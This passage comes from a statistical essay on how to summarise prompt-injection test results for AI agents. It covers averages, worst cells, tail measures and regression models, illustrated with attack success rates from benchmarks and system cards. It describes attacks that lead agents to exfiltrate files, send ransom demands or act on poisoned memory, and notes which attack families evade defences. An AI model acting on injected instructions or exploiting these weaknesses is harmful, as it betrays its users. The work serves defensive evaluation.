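The testers developed their attacks on a random subset of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace and measured success on the rest, so the 81% does not come from fitting the attacks to the tasks used for scoring. The same attacks worked in simulations of travel booking, banking and Slack, although the testers had not designed them for those settings. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about a particular system, which makes a bad cell easier to find and exploit.

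CAISI also reported a separate rate for each of the five malicious tasks behind its 57% average. In the mildest, the agent sent a harmless email to a stranger. In the most severe, it emailed the user's five largest files to an outsider, deleted the originals and sent a ransom demand. Running a malicious program had a high success rate and severe consequences. Stealing the files seldom succeeded but would do great damage. The individual rates changed considerably when the testers allowed 25 attempts at each task.

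This breakdown shows a problem with reporting only the highest attack success rate, as well as with reporting averages. In the cell with the highest rate, the attacker may achieve nothing of value. If an attack that sends a harmless email succeeds 90% of the time and one that steals files succeeds 10% of the time, most operators should worry more about the file theft. The worst cell is a good guide to danger only if the malicious tasks are about equally harmful, or if the tester weights each rate by the damage.

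### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues tested whether published defences would survive an attacker who adapts to them. They took 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to work and used feedback to improve its attempts. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

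Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in every case. So the worst result from an automated search can still be well below what people would achieve. Nasr and colleagues accept that no test can prove a defence robust, but in a good test, evaluators try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail.

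Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that many real ones lack, including ample computing power and, against some filters, access to the filter's confidence score for detecting an attack. They deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break. Their results are strong evidence that near-zero attack success rates on fixed attack lists mean little against a determined opponent, but they don't show how many real attackers would go to such trouble.

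### Attacks that stay close to the task

Current models resist many of the older attacks, but they can be much weaker against a family of attacks that earlier tests left out. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared attacks by the attacker's goal. A fixed-target attack usually has a goal unrelated to the user's request, such as changing a password while the agent is arranging a payment. A near-target attack produces a result that looks like the job the user asked for but contains an error or something harmful, such as an announcement with the wrong starting time or a payment for the wrong amount.

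Gong and colleagues tested seven models on AgentDojo and on a newer set of agent tasks called AgentDyn. They tried three attacks from each family at each place where the agent read outside material, and counted a success if any of the three worked. The results on AgentDyn were:

| Model | Fixed target | Near target, incorrect result | Near target, harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 16.5% | 4.1% |
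| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.0% | 16.8% | 4.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 6.3% | 31.6% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.1% | 32.0% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 35.3% | 11.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0% | 41.0% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.0% | 43.4% | 10.4% |

On AgentDojo, fixed-target attacks succeeded 1.5% to 5.9% of the time, while near-target attacks that sought an incorrect result succeeded 7.5% to 32.4% of the time. Both families had the same number of attempts, and nobody adapted either of them to a particular model, so the gap did not come from greater effort by the attacker. A tester who used only fixed targets could have reported a worst rate of 1.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on AgentDyn, where the wider test found 43.4%.

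Some of the incorrect results in these figures are minor, such as a payment scheduled a day late, and the rates for harmful results are much lower. Most near-target attacks also counted as successful if the agent made the specified tool call, whereas fixed-target attacks counted only if the simulated environment showed the intended effect. That difference may explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to account for a jump from 1% to 43%.

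Gong and colleagues also ran larger tests in which the models answered questions about documents, summarised them or completed code. In these tests, GLM-5.3 did slightly better than Claude Opus 5 against fixed targets (0.9% against 2.4%) and much worse against near targets with an incorrect result (35.7% against 19.2%). The order could not reverse if each model had a single level of robustness and each attack a single level of strength. The 1.5-point gap is small enough for grading errors to matter, but even if the two models are equal against fixed targets, a buyer who tested only those attacks would miss the much larger gap against near targets.

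The same tests suggest that choosing the attack for each scenario matters more for language models than for image classifiers. A single near-target attack made GPT-5.6 Sol produce the attacker's intended wrong result 15.9% of the time, but at least one of three such attacks worked in 33.0% of cases. The combined rate would have stayed at 15.9% if all three attacks had worked on the same tasks, and would have been about 40% if their successes had been independent. The observed 33.0% is closer to 40%, so different attacks often succeeded on different tasks.

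### When the two measures favour different models

Recent results for web agents resemble the example of P and Q. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nine simulated websites with five types of attack. Four types placed hostile content in a web page, for example in a pop-up or an advertisement, and the fifth added hostile text to the user's own instruction.

| Model | Average over websites | Highest rate for any attack type |
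|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 9.7% | 32.5% (user's instruction) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.2% | 24.5% (distracting notice on the page) |

A buyer would choose GPT-6.1 Sol based on averages but Claude Sonnet 4.5 based on the worst attack type. Each model had 900 runs divided among the five types, so chance could explain part of the eight-point gap in the last column.

The choice also depends on which attacks are possible. None of the four types of web-page attack succeeded against GPT-6.1 Sol more than 0.5% of the time. If an operator is sure that no outsider can alter its users' instructions, it can leave out the type of attack that does this, and GPT-6.1 Sol is then far ahead on both measures. A maximum is meaningful only for a stated set of attacks that the attacker could carry out.

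### Dependence on the cells tested

Critics object that a maximum reflects the tester's list of attacks as much as the system. For example, in *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) used attacks that sought the same harmful outcomes by different means to test a defence that detects and removes injected text. Averaged over five models, attacks that told the agent what to aim for succeeded 2.4% of the time, attacks that misled it about the meaning of something it had read 9.5%, and false claims about the current state of affairs 12.1%. Adding false claims about the current state to a test that used only the first kind of attack would therefore raise the highest rate for any kind about fivefold.

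Even a complete list of known attacks can miss the worst one, because an attacker can combine them. Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifier kept 83.8% accuracy against an attacker who chose between rotation and noise for each image, but only 62.6% against one who could blend the two. The result also depends on how testers search. Huang and colleagues raised the average attack success rate over their eight models from 15.2% to 20.4% by letting the attacker learn from earlier runs, without adding any runs.

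Advocates of reporting the maximum reply that an average also depends on which cells are listed, and is easier to manipulate. If a developer adds 27 more cells at 2% to the table of 27, the average falls from 5.3% to 3.6%, while the worst cell stays at 90%. They also treat the observed maximum as a lower limit on how badly the system can fail, since further testing may reveal a worse failure but can't erase a real one already found.

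This reply is sound for a single system but weaker for comparisons between systems. A developer who tries three attacks will usually report a lower maximum than one who tries 300, so careless testing can make a system look safer. AutoAttack addresses this by running the same four attacks on every model. Croce and Hein call it a minimal test for any new defence, not the ultimate attack. Agent testers could likewise use a common set of attacks for comparisons, then run a separate adaptive search on each system and state its budget.

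### A number that can only grow

Adding a cell to a table can raise the maximum attack rate but never lower it. Suppose 1% of all possible cells are bad. A table with N randomly chosen cells includes at least one bad cell with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 24% for 27 cells, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. The highest of many measured rates also tends to be above its true value because of chance errors.

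Some of this growth is informative, because a larger table covers more of what attackers could try, and attackers can try more than 27 cells. But the growth also makes a maximum hard to interpret without the number of cells and attempts behind it, and two maxima are comparable only if the testers searched equally hard.

### When every system fails

Testers who search long enough may find an attack that beats any given system. Attacks succeeded against all 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues studied and all 13 models in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. If every product's worst cell has an attack success rate near 100%, that rate doesn't help anyone choose between them. Sagawa and colleagues warn of a similar problem in training, where guarding against too wide a range of conditions prepares models for implausible ones. They therefore defined their groups in advance, using what they knew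 about misleading cues.

Testers can limit the table to attacks that an outsider could deliver in the agent's actual job. They can also let the attacker choose the attack for each scenario and report the share of scenarios in which the agent fails. This share often distinguishes between systems that have all failed at least once. In the Arena, it was 35% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference that a buyer would miss if told only that both models had failed.

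The worst cell does not reflect partial protection. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attackers, even though a determined one gets through. But if a filter blocks 99 out of 100 attacks and the remaining one always works, the maximum stays at 100%. The maximum also doesn't show how common failures are. A configuration where one attack succeeds 90% of the time and 99 others succeed 2% of the time has the same worst cell as one where 50 attacks succeed 90% of the time, although an attacker would find a way into the second much sooner. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), which sets out to find the samples that are easiest to attack, avoids a single score for this reason and assesses the severity of failures separately from their coverage.

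## Measures of the tail

A tail measure covers only the worst part of the results, but more than one cell. It is a compromise between the average, which can hide a single disastrous attack, and the maximum, which can be the same whether there is one such attack or fifty. Banks and insurers have long used tail measures because a firm that makes money in most years can still go bankrupt in a single bad year.

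### Quantiles and the mean of the worst tenth

To find a quantile, a tester sorts the cells from lowest to highest attack success rate. The 90% quantile is the lowest rate with at least 90% of the cells at or below it. In the hypothetical 27-cell table, 26 cells (96.3%) have a rate of 2% and one has a rate of 90%. The 90% and 95% quantiles are therefore both 2%, while the 97% quantile is 90%. A quantile marks where the tail begins but does not show how high the rates beyond that point are.

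Conditional value at risk (CVaR) fills that gap. It is the mean of the worst fraction of cells, α. A tenth of 27 cells is 2.7 cells, so the worst tenth consists of the 90% cell and 1.7 cells at 2%, and its mean is (90 + 1.7 × 2) / 2.7 = 34.6%. If q is the quantile at 1 − α, the general formula is:

**CVaR = q + (1 / α) × mean over all cells of [ the excess of the cell's rate over q, or 0 if there is none ]**

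With α at 10%, q is 2%. Only the bad cell exceeds q, by 88 points, so the mean excess across the 27 cells is 88 / 27 = 3.26 points. The CVaR is again 2 + 10 × 3.26 = 34.6%.

| Worst fraction of the 27 cells | Quantile where it begins | Mean of that fraction |
|---|---|---|
| All cells | 2% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 2% | 18.3% |
| 10% | 2% | 34.6% |
| 5% | 2% | 67.2% |
| 3% | 90% | 90% |

As the fraction shrinks, the CVaR moves from the average to the maximum. Unlike the maximum, it reflects how common failures are. If one attack out of 100 succeeds 90% of the time and the rest 2% of the time, the worst tenth averages 10.8%. If 50 of the 100 succeed 90% of the time, the worst tenth averages 90%.

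CVaR, here the mean of the worst tenth, is also the highest average attackers could reach if they could multiply any cell's share of attempts by at most ten. In the 27-cell table, that would raise the bad cell's share from 3.7% to 37% and the average to 34.6%. An attacker can't choose the operator's model or scaffold, though, so for a decision about one configuration, the tester should apply the calculation only to the attacks on that configuration.

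Like an average, a CVaR falls when a developer adds easy cells. With 27 more cells at 2%, the mean of the worst tenth drops from 34.6% to 18.3%. Testers can prevent this by averaging a fixed number of the worst cells instead of a fixed fraction. The three worst cells average 31.3% with or without the added cells.

### Success within k attempts

A small chance also becomes a large one if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

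**chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

While k × p is small, the result is close to k × p, and after that the curve flattens.

The formula applies to one scenario with one value of p, but p varies between real scenarios. In both columns of the table below, the average chance of success per attempt is 1%. In the first column, every scenario has that chance. In the second, one scenario in ten has a 10% chance and the other nine are immune.

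| Attempts per scenario | Share of scenarios broken, equal risk | Share broken, risk concentrated in one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 10% |

For a given average, the expected share of broken scenarios is largest when every scenario is equally at risk, because repeat successes in the same scenario don't add to the count. If the observed share is well below the equal-risk prediction, the successes are probably concentrated in a few scenarios. For example, CAISI measured an average success rate of 57% at one attempt. Under equal risk, success within 25 attempts would be almost certain, but the measured rate was 80%.

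Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same effect in mathematical problems and jailbreaks. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of that chance over many problems shrinks much more slowly, because problems with very low success rates need many more attempts.

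### Forty coding scenarios

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives both attempt-level and scenario-level rates. In its coding test, Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With extended thinking on, meaning the model reasoned at length before acting, and without extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 13 scenarios (32.5%).

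If every attempt had the same independent chance of succeeding, we would expect about 67% of scenarios to break (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰). That is 27 scenarios, twice as many as actually broke. The gap is nearly five standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

The 0.56% corresponds to about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts. These would fit a pattern in which 13 scenarios each have a success rate of 1.7% and the other 27 are immune, since the formula then predicts 12 or 13 broken scenarios. But the 27 may not be immune. A scenario where attacks succeed once in a thousand attempts has an 82% chance of showing no successes in 200 attempts.

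The average of 0.56% greatly understates a persistent attacker's chance of success, since attacks succeeded in a third of the scenarios within 200 attempts. But putting that average into the formula predicts success in two-thirds of the scenarios, which overstates how widespread the weakness is. If a few kinds of task account for most of the danger, an operator could keep the agent away from them. In the card's computer-use test, for example, every successful attack on Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios.

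The scenario-level rate has a large margin of error because it is based on 40 scenarios, not 8,000 attempts, and only testing more scenarios would reduce it. If the 40 are a random sample of similar coding tasks, the 95% interval for the share that would break within 200 attempts runs from about 20% to 48%.

### The same pattern in other tests

The July card also includes a Gray Swan benchmark that builds on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. It uses 1,130 attacks that people had written in a competition and that worked on many models. Against Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 as a computer-use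 agent without safeguards. The equal-risk formula can be applied to all of them:

| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Attempts allowed | Equal-risk prediction | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
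| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | nearly 100% | 57.5% |

The reported rate is below the prediction in every row. The first row is weak evidence, because 0.2% is a rounded figure and a true rate of 0.15% would predict 2.2%. The other rows leave little doubt that the gap is real. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 7% of the time on average, but in 17 of the 40 coding scenarios, all 200 attempts failed.

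Readers can make this check only if a developer publishes more than one number. VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published on prompt injection for their models in the first half of 2026, and only Anthropic showed how attackers' success rate rose with the number of attempts. Outside testers may lead more developers to publish such figures. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new open-weight model, lists the Shade attacker and Gray Swan's prompt injection tests among its pre-release evaluations.

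### A tail in the fallback model

In September, Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5.1 that partly supersedes the July figures. The Gray Swan benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against Opus 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1. The Fable figure comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. When successes are that rare, the 15-attempt success rate is close to 15 times the one-attempt rate whether or not the risk is concentrated, so it does not show how concentrated the risk is.

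The coding results changed more. With the same attacker and 40 scenarios, the attempt-level rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 27. But the new tests used a different configuration, with classifiers that block requests related to hacking and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5.

Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 in the coding test. Fable 5.1's overall attack success rate was 9.26%, worse than that of Opus 5, and attacks succeeded in 31 scenarios. The success rate was 9.77% when Opus 4.8 answered and zero in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard that sent requests to Opus 4.8 was meant to address a different danger, but it exposed users to these attacks. Anthropic says it is working to fix the problem.

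The 369 requests are too few to show that Fable 5.1 is immune, since a true rate of 0.8% could produce no successes. The classifier may also have left the model the less dangerous requests. Even so, the breakdown shows where the weakness is, which neither the attempt-level nor the scenario-level rate could do. A tail measure shows that failures are concentrated, but the tester has to look at individual cells to find out where.

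### Attempts that depend on each other

The formula for k attempts assumes that the attempts are independent, but a real attacker's attempts seldom are, because they often share a method. If a model detects a trick the first time, it will probably detect the next ten variations too, so the attacker succeeds less often than the formula predicts. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged, so its attempts had much in common.

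An attacker who learns from each failure has the opposite effect. If pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the general formula is

**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)**

If each attempt has a constant 1% chance of success, ten attempts will succeed at least once 9.6% of the time. If the attacker improves by one percentage point with each attempt, from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one success is 43%. The defender may learn as well. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely, and an operator who blocks the sender after five suspicious emails limits k, the number of attempts, to five.

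For these reasons, measuring success at several values of k is safer than calculating it from the first attempt. The measured rate already includes any dependence between attempts, although it applies only to attackers who behave like the one in the test.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to handle billions, so a failure too rare to appear in the test could happen every day. Engineers face a similar problem when they estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They use extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics based on the fact that, for a wide range of distributions, the largest values in big samples follow one of a few patterns. The largest values in a small sample can therefore indicate how the maximum will grow as the sample gets bigger.

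Jones and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model's response would show some unwanted behaviour. This is much more informative than sampling one response per query, because a query with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a bad response will almost always look safe when tried once.

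They then converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and looked at the queries with the highest scores. In this tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Fitting and extending that line let them estimate how dangerous the worst query would be in a much larger set.

Suppose that one test query in 10 has at least a 0.01% chance of a bad response, and one in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance. The value of −log p is 9.2 for the first and 6.9 for the second, a drop of a quarter. On a straight line, it drops by another quarter each time the queries become ten times rarer:

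| Share of queries | −log p | Chance of a bad response is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 11% |

About one query in a million fails one time in nine. A test of a few hundred queries would probably include none of these, but ten million queries in use would include about ten.

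Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict when behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis would emerge, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The forecasts depend on two assumptions: the test queries must be a random sample of those the model will receive in use, and the line must stay straight beyond the data. Ordinary users may come close to meeting the first assumption, but attackers violate it because they search for the worst query instead of drawing one at random.

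The method also needs precise success rates for many different scenarios, and current agent tests don't provide them. In the July coding test, 27 of the 40 scenarios had no successes in 200 attempts each. Their true rates could be anywhere from zero to about 1.5%, so only 13 data points are left for estimating the tail. Forecasting would work better with several hundred scenarios and a way to measure small probabilities in each.

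### The choice of cut-off

Critics of tail measures object that the cut-off is arbitrary. The 27-cell table gives no reason to prefer the worst tenth, at 34.6%, to the worst twentieth, at 67.2%, so a developer could pick whichever looked better after seeing the results. A developer could choose the number of attempts in the same way. On a single benchmark, the rate for Opus 4.5 is 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

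Part of the answer is to choose the cut-off before the test, based on what an attacker could do. The right k depends on how many times someone could try before being noticed, and the right fraction depends on how far attackers could concentrate on what works. These are rough judgements, but an operator who reports only an average or a maximum has also chosen a cut-off, because the average covers the worst 100% of cells and the maximum covers only the single worst cell, the smallest fraction the table allows.

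The exact cut-off often doesn't change the ranking. In the earlier example, configuration Q has a better average than P because two of the three attacks on it always fail, but P has the lower mean for every worst fraction below 80%. A buyer who cares about the tail should therefore choose P and needn't decide between 5% and 10%. Fable 5.1 likewise did better than Opus 5 in the revised Gray Swan benchmark at one, ten and 15 attempts. Developers can publish results for a range of cut-offs so buyers can check whether the order changes. If it does, buyers have to decide how persistent their attackers are likely to be.

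### When the attacker changes method

A harder objection is that every tail measure describes the attacks in the test, and no extrapolation from them can anticipate a new method. The September card contains a clear example. Gray Swan had trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reported results for both versions on the same 40 coding scenarios, with thinking on:

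| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

A forecaster could have predicted from the earlier results that more attempts would break more of Opus 5's scenarios, but not that nine out of ten attempts would soon succeed. The order of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 also reversed.

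The average and the maximum also changed when the attacker did, but people are more likely to use a tail measure as a forecast, and so more likely to be misled by it. A fitted curve is reasonable for accidents and for attackers who repeat known methods, but for a new method, testers have to run a new attack.

The stronger attacker's results do not forecast ordinary use either. Anthropic describes the test as highly permissive, because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it was scored on and had 200 attempts at each. The scenario-level rate is also uninformative under those conditions. Probes that check what tools return before the model acts on it cut the attempt-level rate for Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. That reduction would matter against an attacker with only one or two attempts, so a scenario-level rate at small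 values of k would be more useful here than one at 200.

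## Modelling how models, scaffolds and attacks combine

The average, the maximum and the tail measures each summarise the same table of cells and discard most of it. A fourth approach is to estimate the whole table first, including the interactions between models, scaffolds and attacks, and then calculate any summary from it. An operator who has chosen one model and one scaffold could look up the worst attack on that configuration, while a developer could take a weighted average from the same estimates. This approach requires more attempts and more assumptions.

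### Fully crossed designs

A fully crossed factorial design tests every combination of the factors' levels. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) used one to study an attack that plants a false rule in an agent's long-term memory so that the agent later emails a confidential document to the attacker. Nine open-weight models each ran without a defence and with each of six defences. Each combination had 40 runs with the attack and 40 without, for a total of 5,040 runs.

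One defence removed the agent's tool for reading stored memories, and the average attack success rate fell from 88.6% to 11.1%. The crossed design showed that the rate fell from 97.5% or more to zero for eight models but rose from zero to 100% for the ninth, QwQ-32B. The QwQ-32B result did not recur after Leong restarted the software running the model, so it is a better illustration of what a crossed design can reveal than of a lasting weakness.

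Many agent tests don't run every model in every scaffold. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a project that collects and diagnoses agents' failures, covers 22 configurations, but 15 of them use the same scaffold, and five of the seven scaffolds were tested with only one model each. Readers can compare models within the shared scaffold, but they can't tell whether a scaffold tested only with Claude Sonnet 5 would affect another model differently. Measuring that interaction requires at least two models tested in the same two scaffolds.

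### A logistic regression with interaction terms

With a complete table, a tester can fit a regression, which is a formula that predicts each cell from its levels. Adding percentages can produce impossible rates, as it did in the 27-cell table, so statisticians usually add log-odds instead. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds can take any value, positive or negative, and always convert back to a rate between 0% and 100%. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute, use this scale for tests with yes-or-no outcomes. Applied to agents under attack, the full formula is

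**log-odds of success = constant + model + scaffold + attack + (model × scaffold) + (model × attack) + (scaffold × attack) + (model × scaffold × attack)**

Each term in brackets is an adjustment for one particular pair or triple. With three levels per factor, the additive formula needs seven numbers, the pair terms add 12 and the triple terms add eight. The total is 27, the same as the number of cells, so the full formula reproduces the table exactly but doesn't simplify it. It becomes useful when some terms are negligible. If all the triple terms are close to zero, for instance, 19 numbers describe the table.

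Without any of the bracketed interaction terms, the best fit to the 27-cell table predicts a 54% failure rate for the cell that fails 90% of the time. This scale works better than adding percentages, which predicts 24.8%, and it gives no negative predictions. But with the interactions left out, the prediction for that cell is still 36 points too low, and the six harmless cells that share two levels with it are predicted to fail 11.6% of the time instead of 2%.

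### Percentage points or log-odds

An interaction that is large in percentage points can disappear in log-odds, just as it can when the rates are compared as ratios. Suppose that moving from scaffold 1 to scaffold 2 multiplies the odds of a successful attack by nine for both of two models:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Increase in rate | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 8.3% | 7.3 pp | 2.2 |
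| Model B | 10% | 50% | 40 pp | 2.2 |

The log-odds rise by the same amount for both models, so a logistic regression shows no interaction. In percentage points, the increase is more than five times as large for model B.

Percentage points matter for estimating harm because losses depend on how many attacks succeed. Over 10,000 attacks, scaffold 2 adds about 730 successes for model A and 4,000 for model B. A company that uses model B and reads that "the effect of the scaffold does not depend on the model" could badly underestimate the added harm from scaffold 2.

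A logistic regression can also show a strong interaction when two models' attack success rates rise by the same number of percentage points. If one model goes from 1% to 11% and another from 40% to 50%, each has 1,000 more successful attacks per 10,000 attempts, but the odds rise twelvefold for the first and by half for the second. Testers can avoid both mistakes by fitting the regression in log-odds and converting the estimate for each cell back to a percentage before judging which interactions matter.

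### What a share of variance leaves out

Researchers often summarise a factorial test by dividing up the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In the 27-cell table, the three main effects account for 23% of the variance between cells, the interactions between pairs of factors for 46%, and the three-way interaction for 31%. These shares depend on the pattern of the differences between cells and not on their size, so they would be exactly the same if the bad cell had a rate of 3% instead of 90%. A reader who learned only that interactions make up 77% of the variance could not tell whether anything was badly wrong.

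A second problem arises when analysts divide up the variance in single outcomes, each of which is either a success or a failure. Even if every attempt has the same 50% chance of success, some succeed and some fail, and no factor can explain that variation. It makes differences that an operator would care about look small. If attacks succeed 46.5% of the time in one scaffold and 53.5% in another, the seven-point gap explains only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports the same share for scaffolds in a large set of safety benchmark results, and that number alone does not show that scaffolds are unimportant.

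The scaffold can explain a tiny share of the variance in outcomes even when it matters greatly for one cell. Suppose a tester runs ten models against ten attacks in two scaffolds. Every attack success rate is 10%, except that one attack succeeds 60% of the time against one model in scaffold 2. The scaffold averages are 10% and 10.5%, so the scaffold's main effect explains less than 0.01% of the variance. Adding every interaction that involves the scaffold raises the total to 0.7%. Yet moving that model from scaffold 1 to scaffold 2 raises that attack's success rate from 10% to 60%.

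### Showing that an interaction is small

Failing to detect an interaction is not evidence that there is none. In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) tested an AI agent that searches for security flaws, with and without a second model that checks its findings, and with and without fixed rules for accepting them. In 40 runs, ten for each combination, Moutesidis detected no interaction between the two safeguards (p = 0.72), meaning that if there were no interaction, chance would produce an apparent one at least this large 72% of the time. With ten runs per combination, the experiment could easily have missed a substantial interaction.

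An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. The tester sets in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval, usually the 90% interval, lies within that margin. Gringras, for example, registered a margin of two percentage points either way before comparing scaffolds. A noninferiority test is the one-sided version, used to show only that something is not much worse. Moutesidis required the full set of safeguards to keep at least 90% of the agent's genuine findings. They kept 93.8%, but the lower confidence bound was 87.5%, so the system failed the test.

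Establishing equivalence takes a lot of data. If attacks succeed about 5% of the time, showing that an interaction between two models and two scaffolds is smaller than two percentage points takes roughly 1,300 attempts in each of the four cells, and that is enough only if the measured interaction is zero.

Luettgau and colleagues suggest a simpler rule, which treats two models as performing equally well if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other. A fixed margin is safer, because this rule too easily counts models as equal when one has a small sample. For example, the interval for a model with one success in 20 attempts is wide enough to contain the whole interval for a model with 200 successes in 2,000 attempts, although the first model's true rate might be 2% and the second's is close to 10%.

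### Whether the averages carry over

A buyer who sees that one model has a lower average than another wants to know whether the difference would persist with other scaffolds and attacks. The generalizability coefficient, G, addresses this. If each model faces the same set of conditions, and those conditions are a random sample of the ones that matter, then

**G = V / (V + E / k)**

where V is the variance between models' true averages, E is the variance from interactions and chance within each model's results, and k is the number of conditions. G runs from 0, when the averages reveal nothing about lasting differences between models, to 1, when they are perfectly reliable.

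In the 27-cell table, each model faces nine combinations of scaffold and attack. Model A averages 11.8% and the others average 2%, but the estimate of G is exactly zero. The gap between the averages is no larger than scatter among the cells alone would produce, so there is no reason to expect model A to do worse in a tenth condition.

However, a high G does not rule out a bad cell. Suppose model A is at 2% in eight cells and 90% in the ninth, while model B is at 30% in every cell and model C is at 60% in every cell. G is now 0.95. A buyer can be confident that model A has the lowest average, but model A also has the worst cell in the table.

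### Pulling noisy cells towards the pattern

A large table usually has few attempts in each cell, so many of the measured rates are far from the true ones. Hierarchical regressions, also known as multilevel or mixed models, reduce this noise by treating the cells as related. They estimate the general pattern and how far individual cells tend to depart from it. They then move each measured rate towards the pattern, and move it furthest in cells with the fewest attempts. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage. In simplified form,

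**estimate = w × measured rate + (1 − w) × rate predicted by the pattern**

**w = variance of true rates around the pattern / (that variance + the cell's chance variance)**

Suppose the pattern predicts a rate of 5% for a cell, and true rates typically differ from the pattern by three percentage points. If 4 of 20 attacks succeed, the measured rate is 20%. The standard error at a rate of 5% is 4.9 points, so w is 9 / (9 + 23.75) = 0.27, and the estimate is about 9%. If 100 of 500 attacks succeed, the measured rate is still 20%, but w is 0.90 and the estimate is 18.6%.

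Two government bodies now recommend such methods for testing AI. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They gave narrower margins of error for performance on similar new questions than simpler methods did, but required stronger assumptions about the data. They also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but on one the results were fairly consistent for each question and varied more between questions, while on the other more of the variation came from repeated attempts at the same question.

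Luettgau and colleagues designed HiBayES partly for agent tests, which can be so expensive that a tester has fewer than 20 results per task. Agents also tend to succeed or fail at every attempt on a given task, as four models mostly did on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of general assistants. A standard regression fits such results badly. The researchers got a better fit from a beta-binomial regression, which gives each task its own chance of success and allows many of those chances to be close to 0 or 1. They also found an interaction, in which more reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty but helped o1 only on the easy and medium tasks.

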